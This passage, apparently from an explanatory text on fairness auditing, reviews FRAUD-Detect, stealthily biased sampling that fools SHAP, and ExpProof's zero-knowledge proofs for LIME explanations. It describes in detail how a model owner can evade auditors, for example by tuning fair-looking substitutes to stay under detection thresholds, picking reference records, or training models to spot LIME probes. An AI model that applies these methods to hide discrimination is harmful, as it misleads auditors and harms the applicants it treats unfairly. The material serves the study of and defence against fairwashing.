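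Their test, FRAUD-Detect, compares the substitute's errors in the two groups. For each group, the auditor calculates what share of the lender's approvals the substitute approves and rejects, and likewise for the lender's rejections. This gives four rates per group, $C_0$ for men and $C_1$ for women. The test then measures how much they differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(C_0, C_1) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} C_{0,k}\,\ln\frac{C_{0,k}}{C_{1,k}},$$

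and flags the substitute if the result exceeds a threshold. In the example, the divergence is 0 for the honest substitute and 0.23 for the dishonest one. The auditor needs to query only the substitute. The customers who complained supply their own records and the decisions they received.

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on COMPAS, Adult Income (census data for predicting income) and data from a bank's marketing campaign. They used four kinds of real model, with decision trees and logistic regression as substitutes. The divergence rose as they made the substitutes look fairer. For instance, when decision trees imitated a random forest on COMPAS, halving the apparent gap between groups quadrupled the divergence. Across the experiments, honest and dishonest substitutes could differ by more than 0.6.

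Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested an informed owner, who looks for the fairest-looking substitute that agrees closely with the real model and stays below the auditor's threshold. The result depended heavily on that threshold. One COMPAS model, built with AdaBoost, had an approval gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the owner could present a substitute with no gap and escape detection. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap the owner could present was 0.107. They conclude that the test is robust because an informed owner achieves only gaps above 10%, but for this model that is true at the 0.1 threshold and not at 0.2, and even at 0.1 the owner could hide half of the real gap.

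The auditor cannot make the threshold arbitrarily strict, because small samples produce differences by chance. Suppose an honest substitute in the lending example has the same underlying error rates for men and women. With 100 people in each group, a standard approximation suggests that its divergence would exceed 0.1 about 9% of the time and 0.2 less than 1% of the time. With only 25 in each group, it would exceed 0.1 about half the time. The auditor therefore needs complaints from several hundred people to set a threshold strict enough to constrain an informed owner. The honest substitute may also truly be less accurate for one group, which would cause more false alarms.

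The decisions that customers bring also matter because an owner who supplied all the auditor's answers could use one model for the auditor and another for the public. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves, within its formal model of an audit, that fairwashing is undetectable without an outside reference. It proposes adding a second, trusted source of data and derives how the chance of detection depends on how well the auditor can check one source against the other.

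### Testing the reference data behind SHAP values

An owner can also run SHAP correctly on the real model and still influence the result by choosing the reference records from which SHAP takes its replacement values.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) considers an auditor who has found that a company's model favours one group. The company replies that the difference comes from acceptable features, such as income. To check this, the auditor averages SHAP values over many pairs, each comparing a person from the disadvantaged group with a reference record from the favoured group. The feature scores add up to the difference in average outputs, so the auditor can see how much of that difference comes from the sensitive feature. For privacy, the company shares only a sample of records that it chooses from each group. The auditor also has the model's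 outputs for everyone in the company's data, but not their other features.

SHAP scores depend on whom an applicant is compared with. Suppose a lender approves all men, but approves women only if they have a high income. If SHAP compares a rejected low-income woman with a low-income man, gender accounts for the whole difference and scores −1. If it compares her with a high-income man, gender and income score −0.5 each, because changing either one alone would have led to approval. With equal numbers of both kinds of men, gender averages −0.75. A company can make gender look less important by supplying only high-income men, which changes its score to −0.5, and an auditor using the same data would get exactly the same result.

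The auditor's defence is to test whether the company drew its sample at random. Laberge and colleagues use two statistical tests on the model's outputs:

1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of outputs in the company's sample with that in a random sample the auditor draws from the full list of outputs. It looks for the output level at which the shares of records below that level differ most.
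2. The Wald test compares the average output in the sample with the average for the whole group.

The auditor runs both tests on both groups. Each of the four tests has a false alarm rate of 1.25%, so together they wrongly flag an honest sample at most 5% of the time. Laberge and colleagues measured false alarm rates between 3.8% and 5.0% on honest samples.

The tests detected an earlier attack that altered the reference records. They did not detect a company that knew the tests and chose genuine records that kept the outputs looking ordinary. In 46 such attacks, with 200 records from each group, the company cut the sensitive feature's score by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and on bank marketing data, and about 50% on Adult Income and on Communities and Crime. The company accepted a selection method only if the tests flagged its samples less than 10% of the time. The tests flagged honest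 samples up to 5% of the time.

The tests fail partly because they examine only outputs. In the lending example, every man has the same output, so no test of outputs can show that the company left out the low-income men. Comparing incomes would show the omission, and the company could provide the whole group's income distribution without sharing individual records.

The tests are also not very sensitive with 200 records. By the usual formula, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a difference only if the two samples differ by about 16 percentage points at some output level. Comparing the company's sample with the full list of outputs, which the auditor already has, would lower this to about 11 points, and also increasing the sample to 2,000 would lower it to under 4. A simpler remedy is to let the auditor choose the records at random from a numbered list. The company would share no more data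 than before, but it would have to fix the list in advance so that it could not rearrange the records.

### Proving the explanation without revealing the model

A cryptographic commitment is a short string that the owner computes from private data, such as a model's weights, and publishes in advance. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the owner cannot later claim that it came from different weights. The owner can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a computation on the committed data gave a stated result, without revealing anything else about the data. An owner who cheats has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

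Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply both tools to LIME. In their system, the bank and customer proceed as follows:

1. Before any customer applies, the bank publishes a commitment to the model's weights. The model's architecture is public. The bank also fixes LIME's settings, either publicly or in a commitment, and commits to a secret random number.
2. The customer sends an application and another random number.
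3. The bank computes the decision and the LIME explanation. The two random numbers together determine the altered records that LIME uses, so neither side can choose them.
4. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
5. The customer's software checks the proof against the published commitment, without seeing the weights.

The proof has to show that the bank generated the altered records from the agreed random numbers, ran the committed model on each one, weighted the results correctly and fitted the linear model properly. Repeating the fitting inside the proof would be slow, so the bank proves only that the fit is close to the best possible, by supplying a lower limit on the error that any linear model could achieve. If the limit is 4.00 and the bank's explanation has an error of 4.02, that error is at most 0.02 above the lowest possible, and the customer does not need to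 know how the bank found the explanation.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 hidden units and fewer than a thousand weights. The random forests had five or six decision trees. Each explanation used 300 altered records. On a server with 64 processors, generating a proof for a neural network's explanation took at most about 1.5 minutes. Checking the proof took at most 0.12 seconds, and its size was at most 13 kilobytes. Rounding the weights to four decimal places, which the proof software requires, reduced the networks' accuracy by about 1%.

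The bank does most of this computation. The version of LIME that Yadav and colleagues consider most practical took 1.17 minutes per proof. At that speed, a bank that explained 10,000 decisions a day would need nine such servers running almost continuously. It could reduce the load by proving only the explanations that customers contest. Proofs for larger models would take longer, because each proof has to cover the model's output for every altered record. An image network with millions of weights is thousands of times larger than the models in these tests.

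For models of a feasible size, the proof solves the bouncer problem for a single customer. Every proof refers to the same commitment, so the bank cannot explain a different model to each person, provided customers check that they all see the same published string. The commitment also makes paired tests more convincing, because a bank that gave two matched applicants opposite decisions under one commitment cannot say that it updated the model in between. The same approach could prevent the manipulation that Laberge and colleagues studied. The company would commit to its full dataset, and both sides would supply random numbers to select the reference records. Yadav and colleagues did not build this version, and it would not help if the company committed to a doctored dataset.

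A valid proof does not rule out that the committed model was designed to produce misleading explanations. A bank could commit to one of the disguised models built by Slack and colleagues, which detect LIME's altered records and give harmless answers to them. The bank would then compute LIME correctly, and the customer would receive a misleading explanation with a valid proof. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop an owner from training a model to produce innocuous explanations. They suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof of training, which would show that the weights came from a declared procedure, but someone would still have to judge whether the procedure and the training data were acceptable.

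The proof also does not show that LIME describes the model well. If an application is far from the boundary between approval and rejection, all 300 altered records may get the same decision. LIME then has no differences to explain, but a proof of its empty explanation would still be valid. Yadav and colleagues address this with BorderLIME, which first looks for a nearby application that gets the opposite decision and explains the model there. Its explanations matched the model's behaviour at least as well as LIME's, but each proof took 4.85 minutes.

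Fixing LIME's settings in advance prevents the bank from adjusting them for each customer, but the bank can still try many settings beforehand and commit to the ones that make its model look best overall. An auditor can limit this by choosing the settings, but should do so after the bank has committed to its weights, so that the bank cannot train the model to suit them.
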